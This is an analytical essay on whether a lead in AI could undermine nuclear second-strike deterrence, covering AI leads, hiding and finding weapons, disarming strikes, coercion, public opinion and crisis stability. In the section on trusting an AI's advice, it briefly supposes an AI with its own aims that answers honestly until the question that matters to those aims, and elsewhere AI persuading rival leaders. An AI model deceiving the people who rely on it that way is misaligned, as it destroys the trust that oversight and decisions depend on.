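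A country that leads in AI models does not necessarily lead in military forces. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread, and that how well a country absorbs them often matters more than whether it invented them. Slow adoption would delay both sides, but the attacker has more to absorb because its sensors, weapons, cyber tools and defences must all work on the same day.

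### What would make a short lead last

A lead of a few months could grow if AI did the research on the next AI. Even a lead that did not grow would be worth more if AI sped up military research. Suppose it made research ten times as fast. A seven-month lead would then be worth 70 months of work at the old pace, or nearly six years. But AI can't hurry every part of a project. If sea trials, flight tests and construction take up a share f of the time, and AI does everything else k times faster, the whole project runs

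1 / (f + (1 − f) / k)

times as fast. With f at a quarter and k at ten, this comes to about three times, and the seven-month lead is worth about 22 months. Even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 28 months.

The rival would still reach the same point seven months later unless the leader pulled further ahead. The leader could do that with more computing power, but past trends suggest it would need far more. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. On past trends, that alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, a three-year lead would take about 2,000 times the rival's computing power.

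Automated research might break this pattern, which comes from years when people did most of the work. ChinaTalk notes that AI research is mostly software work, so a model that can code by itself can help build its successor. But ChinaTalk also thinks China is closest to the United States in coding by AI agents. If research began to compound, it might do so in both countries within months.

Secrecy could also lengthen the lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about half of the 13 months for China. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs also benefit from following the American ones because they can buy training data more cheaply a few months later, pick up new techniques and perhaps steal models. It estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without distillation and these other advantages. It also adds about two months to the present lead because American labs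 hold back their best models before release. Adding those two months to the 13 or 14 would still give a lead of less than a year and a half.

Pimpale suspects that labs are so evenly matched largely because researchers change jobs and carry secrets with them. Governments might stop this if they treated AI as a military secret. But a rival could erase a lead much faster than research built it by stealing the leader's trained model, a set of numbers called weights that may take up several terabytes. The rival would have the leader's AI at once, though it would still need enough computers to run it.

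An industrial head start matters because the leader has to build what its AI designs. Pimpale thinks a longer race would favour China, which has more capacity to make chips and power data centres. He also doubts that AI can easily replace the practical knowledge of people who run production lines. A country that led in AI but had too few factories might design a good interceptor quickly and then take years to build enough of them. The most dangerous leader would be ahead in both AI and industry, but the United States currently leads in AI while China has the stronger industry.

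### Advances that rivals cannot see

A rival can watch new satellites, interceptors and seabed sensors being deployed, but it may not notice when another state gets better at analysing intelligence it already collects. An intrusion into a command network also stays hidden until someone finds it. States can also put software into use without waiting for new hardware. In the formula, hidden advances combine a short B with a long D, which gives the longest windows.

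Rivals may also fail to notice when another state's AI crosses an important threshold. In 1949, American and British aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. Even then, some senior American officials needed more evidence before they believed the test had happened. According to the Modern War Institute article, no similar method is likely to detect the first superintelligent AI.

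Although hidden advances help an attacker find weapons and delay orders, they don't intercept missiles. Pimpale concedes that a large missile defence would be hard to build in secret and would suit an open build-up better than a surprise attack. An attacker therefore has to choose between surprise and a strong defence. Without a defence, an attacker willing to let five of Russia's 1,796 ready warheads land would have to destroy 99.7 per cent of them before launch. Surprise is more useful against China, which in peacetime has few warheads on its missiles and may have no submarine at sea.

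The attacker may also find it hard to tell when its advantage is large enough. According to the Modern War Institute article, decisive leads in the contest between hiding and finding are likely to be "fleeting and hard to assess in real time". Suppose an attacker is ahead of its rival's submarines 30 per cent of the time, and the same is true of its rival's launchers and command system. If these periods are independent, all three overlap 2.7 per cent of the time, or about ten days a year, and the attacker has to know which days. A large AI lead would probably make the three periods coincide more often.

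A threatened state can take general precautions without knowing what its rival has learned, such as changing its submarines' routines, replacing software in its command system and keeping more weapons dispersed. But these measures cost money, and a government with no evidence of danger may put them off. The Soviet Union kept sending noisy submarines into the Atlantic for years before it responded to American listening.

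### Deception and the limits of computing

Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* is the most developed argument that better computers will not expose hidden forces. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a 2025 review of the book, Lin distinguishes two reasons for this claim.

The data an AI uses to find enemy launchers may be false. A satellite image may show a launcher under a bridge while an intercepted message places it 50 kilometres away, and the enemy may have planted either. To choose between them, the AI needs a theory of how the enemy deceives. It can't learn that theory entirely from the data, because the enemy may have corrupted the rest of it too.

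The other reason is computational complexity, or how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Many arrangements of forces can fit the same sensor reports. If each of 40 contacts could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a trillion combinations. Adding 20 decoys would multiply that number by about a million, and a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only ten of those 20 in the same time. Geist argues that, in general, the computing needed for complete awareness of a battlefield grows faster than anyone can supply it.

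AI can also produce the deception. In another review, Karadeniz (2025) describes the "fog-of-war machines" in Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* as systems that combine faked images, false signals and radar deception. The Modern War Institute article adds underwater drones that could change their signatures to imitate a missile submarine. According to Lin, Geist thinks AI would help the hider most. The hider knows its own forces and can test disguises against them, while the attacker must plan without knowing which disguises it will meet.

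The record of past forecasts of complete awareness gives Geist's argument some support. Lin repeats a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. In 2025, near the end of that period, Israel claimed to have disabled only about half of Iran's missile launchers, even though it controlled the air.

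Lin also provides much of the best counterargument. Complexity results describe the worst case, and real battlefields may pose easier problems. An attacker that can check 40 contacts separately needs only 40 checks, however many combinations there are. Approximate answers may also be good enough. If software could narrow the position of each of China's 132 intercontinental launchers to two places, an attacker could hit every possible location with 264 warheads.

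The reply is even stronger when one side's AI is much better, because a state years behind would test its decoys against its own weaker detectors and might never learn that its rival could recognize the decoys.

This is a good answer to the claim that tracking must remain intractable. The difficulty of a particular search depends on how many convincing decoys the hider can deploy and how often it can break contact, and computing theory can't determine either. Geist's point about false data is stronger, because even a much more capable AI has no sure way to check, before war begins, whether it has understood the enemy's deception correctly.

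### Four kinds of rival

Where two powers have equal AI, premise 4 usually fails. The United States and China are close to this case, since a seven-month lag is short compared with the years it takes to build satellites and interceptors. China could use all the low-tech ways of hiding its weapons and have its own AI search its forces and networks for weaknesses. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that as long as China keeps Washington uncertain about a first strike, it gains time to strengthen its forces, which prolongs the uncertainty. This works only if a state that has lost its concealment can recover it. If finding weapons became permanently easier than hiding them, equal AI would let each power disarm the other by striking first, and the outcome would depend on premise 2, that an attacker can find and destroy nearly all the weapons.

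A leader several years ahead is much more dangerous. If its lead is three years and the build-up takes five, its rival would have comparable AI for the last two. Until then the rival would depend on simpler measures, such as more missiles, decoys and faster launchers. Pimpale expects a nuclear build-up to work in the short term, because even a state without advanced AI can produce warheads and missiles in bulk. But he thinks the leader would gain from a longer race. Earlier arms races ended partly because both sides found them too expensive, whereas AI would keep lowering costs for the side that was ahead.

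He also argues that the leader could defeat each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise another. That is plausible for software, but a new sensor or interceptor still has to be tested and produced. This case depends on premise 4, and whether that premise holds depends more on how fast the leader can build new systems than on how fast its AI can design them. A fast takeoff would matter most by producing hidden advances, which need little construction.

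Russia has a large arsenal but no frontier AI of its own. Pimpale expects it to rely on open-source models several years behind the frontier. That may underestimate what Russia could obtain. An Epoch AI comparison found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. Russia would still need enough computing power to use them for research, and its generals might fear hidden flaws in a foreign model. Companies could also stop releasing the weights of their best models.

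Without its own AI industry, Russia can't count on time to restore the balance. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a nuclear state that cannot develop or deploy AI will eventually lose to better technology and a larger economy, perhaps through political collapse like the Soviet Union's. This may be right over decades, but it doesn't show that Russia's retaliation would fail. Even if premise 4 is true for Russia, an attacker still has to find hundreds of mobile missiles and the submarines at sea, block the order to retaliate and intercept nearly all the surviving missiles. Russia already has most of its countermeasures, including mobile launchers, defended submarine bastions, the Perimeter system and a working missile industry. Whether its deterrent survives therefore depends on premises 2 and 3. China might also supply AI or warning data, since it would have reason to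 fear being next.

Small nuclear powers have the least room for error. If a strike destroyed 90 per cent of North Korea's 60 or so warheads, about six would remain. American interceptors can already engage more than that if the warheads come without good decoys, so an attacker might not need a lead of several years in AI to protect its own territory. North Korea can add tunnels and decoys. To discourage a decapitation strike, it also declared in 2022 that an attack endangering its nuclear command system would trigger a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". A desperate state could also threaten to explode weapons on its own soil, and Pimpale suggests bombs designed for heavy fallout. But an attacker could destroy such bombs first, and most of the fallout would land on the state that used them.

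North Korea's best protection may be its location, because its shorter-range missiles can reach Seoul and Tokyo and it borders China. Premise 5, the leader's willingness to strike, probably matters more there than further progress in detection.

For Britain, premise 2 depends on the one submarine it keeps on patrol. The obvious fix would be to keep a second at sea, but refit delays have left few available. Unlike North Korea, Britain is allied with the United States, whose AI could check British submarines for sounds that a Russian or Chinese system might learn to recognise.

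## Whether a leader able to disarm a rival would strike or coerce

Even if a state could disarm its rival before the rival repaired its weaknesses, a leader would still have to order the strike or convince the rival that the order was coming. Premise 5 of the argument against MAD is that a leader would do one or the other. The case for this premise rests mostly on casualties. Leaders hold back from a disarming strike partly because it would kill millions of civilians, but accurate low-yield weapons would kill far fewer. A leader who expected few deaths and no retaliation would have much less reason to hold back.

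The death estimates behind this argument vary widely. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025), an essay on why states have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, cites Lieber and Press's calculation that a strike on China's silos with Minuteman missiles would kill 3 to 4 million people, and that precise weapons might cut the toll to as few as 700. Pimpale expects tens of thousands of deaths from a strike on a whole arsenal, which he calls "well within the range of wars nations are willing to start". The low figures are much more plausible for silos in a desert than for launchers on the road or bomber bases beside cities. The argument also assumes that the prospect of mass deaths was restraining leaders.

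### Morality or fear of retaliation

Fear of retaliation is enough to explain why nobody attacks a rival with a secure second strike, so only cases in which the stronger side had little nuclear retaliation to fear could reveal moral restraint. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, examined several such cases in her 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo*, including the Korean, Vietnam and 1991 Gulf wars. She argues that American leaders came to see using nuclear weapons as wrong even where it might have helped, or expected the public and allies to see it that way. During the Korean War, many of Eisenhower's officials thought atomic weapons could halt the Chinese army, but in her account he worried too much about the reaction at home and abroad to use them.

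There were often practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons, too. In Korea, good targets were scarce, and the Soviet Union might have retaliated against American allies. Before the 1991 war, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had his staff study nuclear options. He later wrote that badly damaging a single Iraqi armoured division spread across the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, which was reason enough to reject the idea even without a taboo. Tannenwald's cases are good evidence that leaders worried about moral condemnation, but they rarely show that this worry was the deciding factor.

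A few episodes come closer to a disarming strike. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, head of the US Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him. In 1953 Eisenhower wondered in a memo to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war (attacking now to avoid a worse war later) the following year. In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on Chinese nuclear sites.

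Eisenhower's memo shows that moral reasoning can favour an attack as well as forbid one. His objection in 1954 was partly practical. He asked a group of officers what the United States would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. A low-casualty strike would avoid the ruins but leave the defeated country with its government, army and industry, and a strong reason to build new weapons. The attacker would have to occupy the country, or watch it indefinitely and strike again whenever it rearmed.

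Greater accuracy could remove most of the moral objection to nuclear use if that objection rests on the ordinary rule against killing civilians, but it would change nothing if the objection is a taboo on the weapon itself, which would forbid a tiny bomb in an empty desert as strictly as a large one. Tannenwald told Washington Monthly that the strongest restraint on nuclear use is the habit of treating these weapons as a category apart from all others. Chemical weapons give her view some support. After the First World War, their defenders argued that gas killed fewer soldiers than high explosive did, but people still regarded it as illegitimate.

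Accuracy has weakened other norms, though. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes how armed drones unsettled the norm against assassination, once officials could present a killing as a precise act of self-defence that spared bystanders. In 2017, the essay notes, James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, asked, "What if I bring real precision to these weapons?" and answered that it might make them more usable. Campaigners often condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate, and the essay warns that this language could help people who claim to have built one that isn't.

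### What the public would accept

Surveys can vary the number of deaths while keeping everything else the same, which isn't possible with historical cases. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) gave Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear weapon. Respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill equal numbers of civilians, and the odds of success varied between groups. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) described a war that Iran had started by attacking an American ship. The United States could invade and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender.

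| Scenario | Choice | Preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda laboratory | Both strikes 90% likely to succeed | 19% |
| Al-Qaeda laboratory | Nuclear 90%, conventional 70% | 39% |
| Al-Qaeda laboratory | Nuclear 90%, conventional 45% | 51% |
| War with Iran | Nuclear strike kills 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| War with Iran | Nuclear strike kills 2 million civilians | 48% |

When the two weapons worked equally well, most people avoided the nuclear one, but much of that aversion disappeared when the nuclear weapon worked better. Press and colleagues concluded that the public's objections were mostly practical, and that opponents chiefly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow. In the Iranian scenario, reducing the deaths to one twentieth raised the share who preferred the strike by only eight points, and hardly changed the share who approved of it when asked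 separately. Stanford News (2017) reports that 60 per cent would approve of killing 2 million Iranians, and that Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were significantly more likely to support nuclear use.

These results don't fit the casualty argument well. If 2 million deaths put off so few people, reducing the toll removes only a weak restraint. The most relevant survey concerned a preventive strike on North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. A third of Americans supported a nuclear attack, a share that Koch and Wells (2019) call shocking in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* Support hardly fell when the scenario included a million dead North Korean civilians. Still, most respondents did not want the attack.

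Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino reported in 2022 that British, French and Israeli respondents also supported nuclear use when it worked better than the alternative. NSC 68, an influential American policy paper of 1950, expected Americans to rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, though many would doubt that it was just, and expected more such doubts in Western Europe. Schwartz (2024) tested NSC 68's prediction that people are stricter with other countries than with their own. In his experiments in the United States and India, between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, according to his account in Lawfare. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons.

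Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iranian experiment in 2020, adding questions about the law and ethics of war, and found that norms against targeting civilians did restrain opinion. Other researchers found that telling people about the disadvantages of nuclear use reduced their support for it. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians rejected even a demonstration explosion in an empty area, which suggests that some people object to the weapon itself. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) argue that fictitious scenarios leave out real political stakes, and they based their own experiment on Donald Trump's remarks about nuclear weapons during the 2016 campaign.

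American support for the 1945 bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the only use of nuclear weapons in war, fell from 85 per cent just after the war to 45 per cent in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. A later survey asked in more detail about alternatives to the bombing. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, from the Stanford security centre CISAC, concludes that the public still has no ethical taboo against using nuclear weapons and prefers whatever wins the war and saves American lives.

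These surveys don't show what a president would do. Respondents face no consequences and accept the stated odds, while a leader would have to ask where the odds came from. In the Iranian scenario the war has already begun and the nuclear strike saves American soldiers, whereas a disarming strike in peacetime would save no one immediately. Reid Pauly's study of American war games played between 1958 and 1972 found that the participating officials and experts were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers. The surveys are better evidence that a president who ordered a successful low-casualty strike would probably not face a revolt at home, which removes one constraint on striking but does not give a president a reason to do it.

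### Law and climate

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. It also requires proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. In 2013 the Obama administration told the US military to apply both rules to its nuclear plans. Scott Sagan and the lawyer Allen Weiner argue that the smallest American weapons can satisfy both rules against military targets. A disarming strike might pass the proportionality test even if it killed many civilians, because removing a rival's entire arsenal would be such a large military advantage. Jeffrey Lewis and Sagan would add a stricter rule, under which the United States would use nuclear weapons only on targets it can't reliably destroy any other way.

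A separate body of law governs starting a war. The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, and few lawyers would accept a strike on a state merely because it was likely to be dangerous later, even if the strike killed few people. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found nuclear use generally contrary to the law of war, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, which a leader could always claim. Officers might still refuse an order to strike. John Hyten, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and then propose lawful options.

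Climate effects might restrain an attacker even if it faced no retaliation, because smoke from its strike would spread over its own farmland too. Some climate scientists estimate that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve billions of people. Others, including a group at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that modelled a war between India and Pakistan, calculate that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. The scientists disagree mainly about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

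Desert silo fields contain little to burn. A heavy strike on China's new silos would release 162 megatons, and atmospheric nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 released more than 200 without any clear cooling. The risk of cooling would therefore matter more to a leader planning to hit ports and airfields near cities. It would matter most if the attack failed and the victim's surviving warheads set the attacker's own cities on fire.

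### Whether a president would believe the machine

Kennedy faced a smaller version of this decision in October 1962, after American aircraft had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. On 21 October he asked General Walter Sweeney, head of the Air Force's Tactical Air Command, what an air strike could achieve. Sweeney told him that even in the best conditions it would probably miss some of the known missiles. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said it would destroy 90 per cent of them at best. Kennedy was already leaning towards a naval blockade, and he ordered one. American intelligence did not know that the Soviet force in Cuba also had about 100 warheads for shorter-range weapons.

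A superhuman AI might improve on Taylor's 90 per cent, but it would have more trouble proving that its list was complete. Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state could be certain of having found every weapon only if it was also certain of having seen through every countermeasure. She added that nobody can test such a capability in advance. That is true of the whole strike, but a government could test parts of the search. A navy could ask the AI to find its own submarines, and analysts could check the claimed positions of a rival's launchers against later photographs. These checks would catch wrong positions but not a launcher the AI had never noticed, because there would be no claimed position to check.

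A leader could estimate how many weapons the AI had missed by checking its list against a source it had not seen. Suppose a spy makes 30 random sightings of a rival's launchers and all of them are on the list. The leader could then be 95 per cent confident only that the list missed no more than about a tenth of the launchers, or about 13 of China's 132 intercontinental launchers. To be equally confident that it missed none, the leader would need about 400 random sightings. Real sightings are also not random, since a launcher hidden well enough to escape the AI would probably escape the spy too.

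Years of correct advice might make up for some of this. If the AI had made 1,000 checkable claims about military positions, all of them correct, and the new claims were of the same kind, the leader could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the chance that all 132 launcher positions were right would be 67 per cent. After 10,000 correct claims, it would be 96 per cent by the same reasoning.

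But the AI's record is useful only to the extent that the new problem resembles the old ones. Success in forecasting economies or designing aircraft would be little evidence that the AI could tell whether a rival had hidden ten launchers in a mine. The rival would be trying to deceive the AI, and might have let it be right about less important things for years. The most useful record would come from a conventional war in which the AI had found a similar enemy's mobile launchers and aircraft had confirmed its findings. Even then, an enemy might have saved its best deceptions for its nuclear force. The record would also be weak evidence of the AI's honesty, because a system with its own aims could answer honestly until it was asked the question that mattered to those aims.

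Leaders do not always reason this way. Presidents already act on intelligence they can't check, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after its intelligence agencies confidently and wrongly reported stocks of chemical and biological weapons. An AI with a decade of good judgments would be more persuasive than those agencies were, and advisers who had doubted it would have a history of being wrong. A long record would probably raise a president's confidence more than the evidence justified.

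The type of government might matter. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that a democratic United States would attack only if it was almost certain of escaping a catastrophic response, and that an authoritarian state would have fewer qualms. The survey results suggest the first prediction is a little optimistic, although American presidents did behave this way during the Cold War. Sam Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours that leaders know what nuclear war looks like, while the consequences of losing an AI race are much vaguer. That should make most leaders cautious, except one who expected their advantage to expire within months and a rival to gain the same advantage.

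### What a nuclear monopoly achieved

The leading state could instead threaten to strike. Pimpale thinks it would have enormous leverage, since it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so those years are the obvious test of how a state behaves when it has no nuclear retaliation to fear.

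The United States got surprisingly little out of its atomic monopoly. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but none had been modified to carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade for almost a year, until an airlift had shown that it wouldn't work. The bomb may have helped deter him from shooting down the transport aircraft. Historians have found no record of the ultimatum that Truman later claimed had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946.

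Part of the explanation is that the American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. In July 1948 the United States had about 50 bombs, all unassembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. About 30 aircraft could carry them. In 1949 an American military committee estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people but would neither force the Soviet Union to surrender nor stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. A state with a modern arsenal and an AI able to track its rival's forces could make a much more frightening threat.

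Politics also explains some of this restraint. Winter-Levy says that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. NSC 68 predicted that the public would rally, so officials may have underestimated what voters would accept. In any case, Stalin could see that Truman was unlikely to destroy Moscow over access to Berlin.

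A threatened government will concede only if refusing seems worse. Let V be the value it places on the thing demanded, L its loss if the threat is carried out, and q the chance that it will be. Conceding makes sense when

q × L > V

In Berlin, L was large, but Stalin apparently thought q was tiny. The ability to disarm a rival completely would raise q, because the attacker would no longer risk its own cities. Accurate weapons would raise q further but reduce L, since the strike would kill fewer people. The victim would still lose its arsenal and face whatever demands came next, so L would remain large for most governments. A state that gives up territory or weapons under threat also has no assurance that the threats will stop, which raises V.

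### Does superiority win crises?

Two statistical studies published in 2013 seem to contradict each other. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about a fifth of the time and other states about a third. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are good for defence but poor for coercion, because a threat to use them over anything less than survival is hard to believe. Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, divided into 52 cases of one state facing one opponent. The side with more warheads won about 54 per cent of the time and the side with fewer about 15 per cent. He argues that a state with less to lose in a nuclear war can take more risks.

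Sechser and Fuhrmann test whether having nuclear weapons helps a state make demands, mostly of opponents without them, while Kroenig tests whether having more nuclear weapons than the opponent helps against another nuclear power. Kroenig's sample is small, because his 52 cases are 26 pairs counted from both sides, and some of the pairs come from the same crisis. Much also depends on how a researcher scores each outcome. Kroenig counts the Cuban missile crisis as an American win, but Craig and Amadae count it among the crises in which Washington made major concessions despite its superiority.

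Both studies probably miss some of the leverage that superiority gives, because a government that expects to lose may give way before any public threat or crisis that researchers could count. More importantly, neither sample contains a state that was confident it could disarm its opponent completely. Theories in which the more determined side wins might not apply to such a state. Lieber and Press note that these theories assume each side can devastate the other, and that without this assumption capability may matter as much as resolve.

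Today's limited leverage over nuclear-armed states is weaker evidence than it seems about whether a leader could coerce a rival it was able to disarm. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but can't force it to do things it strongly resists. The American economy is also about 15 times the size of Russia's. According to Craig and Amadae, the United States could not seriously coerce Russia or China even at the height of its power after the Cold War. All three countries could retaliate, so these examples show that deterrence works, but not what would happen without it.

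North Korea before its first nuclear test in 2006 is a better comparison. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. American commanders estimated that a war would cause more than half a million military casualties in its first three months, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. Washington negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. Against China or Russia, a successful disarming strike would also leave large conventional forces within reach of American allies. Winter-Levy gives Vietnam and Afghanistan as cases where overwhelming technological superiority did not produce political control, though in both the United States was trying to run a country rather than extract a concession.

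A disarming capability might be most useful once a conventional war had begun. Lieber and Press argue that the leaders of a losing state may use nuclear weapons to force a stalemate, because they expect prison or death if they lose. If the stronger side could destroy most of those weapons first, the losing leaders might prefer a safe way out of power, which Lieber and Press call a "golden parachute". The losing leaders would have to believe the offer of safety, and military technology cannot make it believable.

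### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

A state with a large AI lead might never need to threaten a strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a strategy of many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. In its main example, the United States wants independence for Taiwan. It slowly builds an overwhelming conventional advantage, uses propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war over the island would end in humiliation, and slows China's industry and military research with plausibly deniable automated attacks. MAD would formally still hold because China could destroy American cities, but it would protect China less and less.

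Thomas Schelling observed that small steps, which he called salami tactics, work because nuclear retaliation is out of proportion to each of them. Since 2022, Western governments have supplied Ukraine with rocket launchers, then tanks, then longer-range missiles, and in 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire some of those missiles into Russia. Moscow made repeated nuclear threats and loosened its published conditions for nuclear use, but it did not use a nuclear weapon. The threats still helped slow Western aid, because governments feared escalation.

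If each step had a 1 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear response, the combined chance over 50 steps would be about 40 per cent; at 0.1 per cent each, it would be about 5 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* emphasises how hard it is to tell when a demand has stopped being small. That may depend on a ruler's fear of being overthrown or sense of personal honour, so a leader might put up with years of economic sabotage and then react violently to an insult.

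AI could help the stronger state predict those reactions or even shape them, since an AI that understood a rival's leaders well enough might persuade them that concessions were wise. The forum post predicts that such persuasion would work well on someone without help, but that leaders with trustworthy AI advisers would resist it. A government years behind in AI might have to choose between weak advisers and foreign ones it couldn't trust.

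Winter-Levy describes the results so far of non-military pressure on nuclear powers, such as sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns, as extremely mixed, even on issues where the target could usually have given way without serious harm. He accepts that AI might create forms of power that bypass nuclear weapons, but he expects nuclear deterrence to keep protecting the interests a state cares about most, such as its territory and the survival of its government. If he is right, gradual pressure could win a leading state better trade terms, influence over smaller countries and perhaps disputed islands, but the risk would rise steeply as the demands approached its rival's most important interests.

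## What states do when they doubt their second strike

A government under constant pressure from a rival has to ask whether it could still retaliate after an attack. It may never find out, but doubt alone can make a crisis more dangerous. Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

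### When fear is reason enough to strike

Suppose a state expects to lose L1 if it strikes first and L2 if its rival does, and thinks the rival will strike with probability q. Waiting costs q × L2 on average, and striking costs L1 for certain, so striking first looks better when

q > L1 / L2

If both sides' forces are secure, a first strike destroys little. The loss from striking first (L1) is then almost as large as the loss from being struck first (L2), so a leader would have to be nearly certain of an attack to gain by striking. If striking first would cut the loss to a tenth, a leader would gain by striking if there were more than a one in ten chance of attack.

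The earlier version of this rule counted arriving warheads instead of losses. Counting losses makes a first strike less attractive, because each extra warhead does less damage than the one before. By the Pentagon's 1960s estimates, a Soviet strike that halved an American retaliation of 800 warheads would have cut Soviet deaths only from 39 to 30 per cent of the population, so the ratio would have been 0.77 counting deaths, rather than 0.5 counting warheads.

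When the ratio is low, each state's fear can increase the other's. Suppose it is 0.1 for both states. Each sees a 4 per cent chance that the other wants war, and a separate 7 per cent chance that the other has had a false alarm and will fire because of it. The combined chance is 10.7 per cent, which exceeds the ratio, so each should strike, although neither wants war and neither has had an alarm. Once each realises that the other has made the same calculation, q is close to 1. At a ratio of 0.8, the same fears would give neither state reason to strike.

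The rule assumes that leaders care only about average losses at home, that peace brings no losses, and that they have no third choice, such as dispersing their forces or calling the rival. It also treats q as fixed, although preparing to strike would raise it.

It fits two states that can disarm each other better than it fits a leader and a laggard. A state that can't disarm its rival has an L1 at least as large as its L2, since the rival would answer an attack with its whole arsenal, so by the rule it should wait. Its leaders might still fire first if they expected to lose their weapons and then their power, and hoped to shock the rival into stopping. The stronger state might then strike because it feared such an attack.

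### What each precaution costs

Most threatened governments would try something short of a first strike, most obviously building more weapons. But Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that if concealment fails, each new missile may be vulnerable as soon as a state deploys it. A larger arsenal can also alarm the rival, because accurate missiles bought for retaliation can hit its silos too.

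Launching on warning would leave an attacker hitting empty silos, but it would also raise the chance of war by mistake. Suppose a warning system produces a serious false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has about a one in 1,000 chance of being real, and an officer can reasonably disbelieve it. If leaders instead believe that their rival can disarm them, and put the chance of an attack that day at 1 per cent, the same alarm has about a 91 per cent chance of being real.

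Gottemoeller expects that all nuclear forces would have to stand on high alert if they could no longer hide. She also raises the possibility that equal vulnerability would be stabilising. This might be true if both sides could launch before the other's warheads landed, but only as long as neither believed a false alarm.

Delegating launch authority makes it easier for one frightened officer to start a war. During the Cuban missile crisis, four Soviet submarines each carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a later account by an officer aboard one of them, its captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo while American ships were dropping practice depth charges, and his fellow officers calmed him down. Historians dispute parts of this account. Delegation would require the biggest change from China, which keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles.

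Dispersing forces can tempt the rival to strike before the dispersal is complete. If the rival's ratio is 0.1 today and will be 0.5 tomorrow, a rival leader who puts the chance of being attacked at 30 per cent has a reason to strike today but not tomorrow.

Attacking radar satellites would help launchers hide, and leaders might order it early because it kills nobody. The victim could easily take it for the start of a larger attack. Jamming is less drastic than destruction because the operator can switch it off, but in the first minutes the satellite's owner may not know whether it has been jammed or destroyed.

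The most extreme precaution is a doomsday machine, a term that Herman Kahn popularised in 1960 for a device that would automatically destroy humanity if an enemy took a forbidden action. Kahn thought it unacceptable because the harm from an error would have no limit. The Soviet Perimeter system was less extreme because it left the final decision to people in a bunker.

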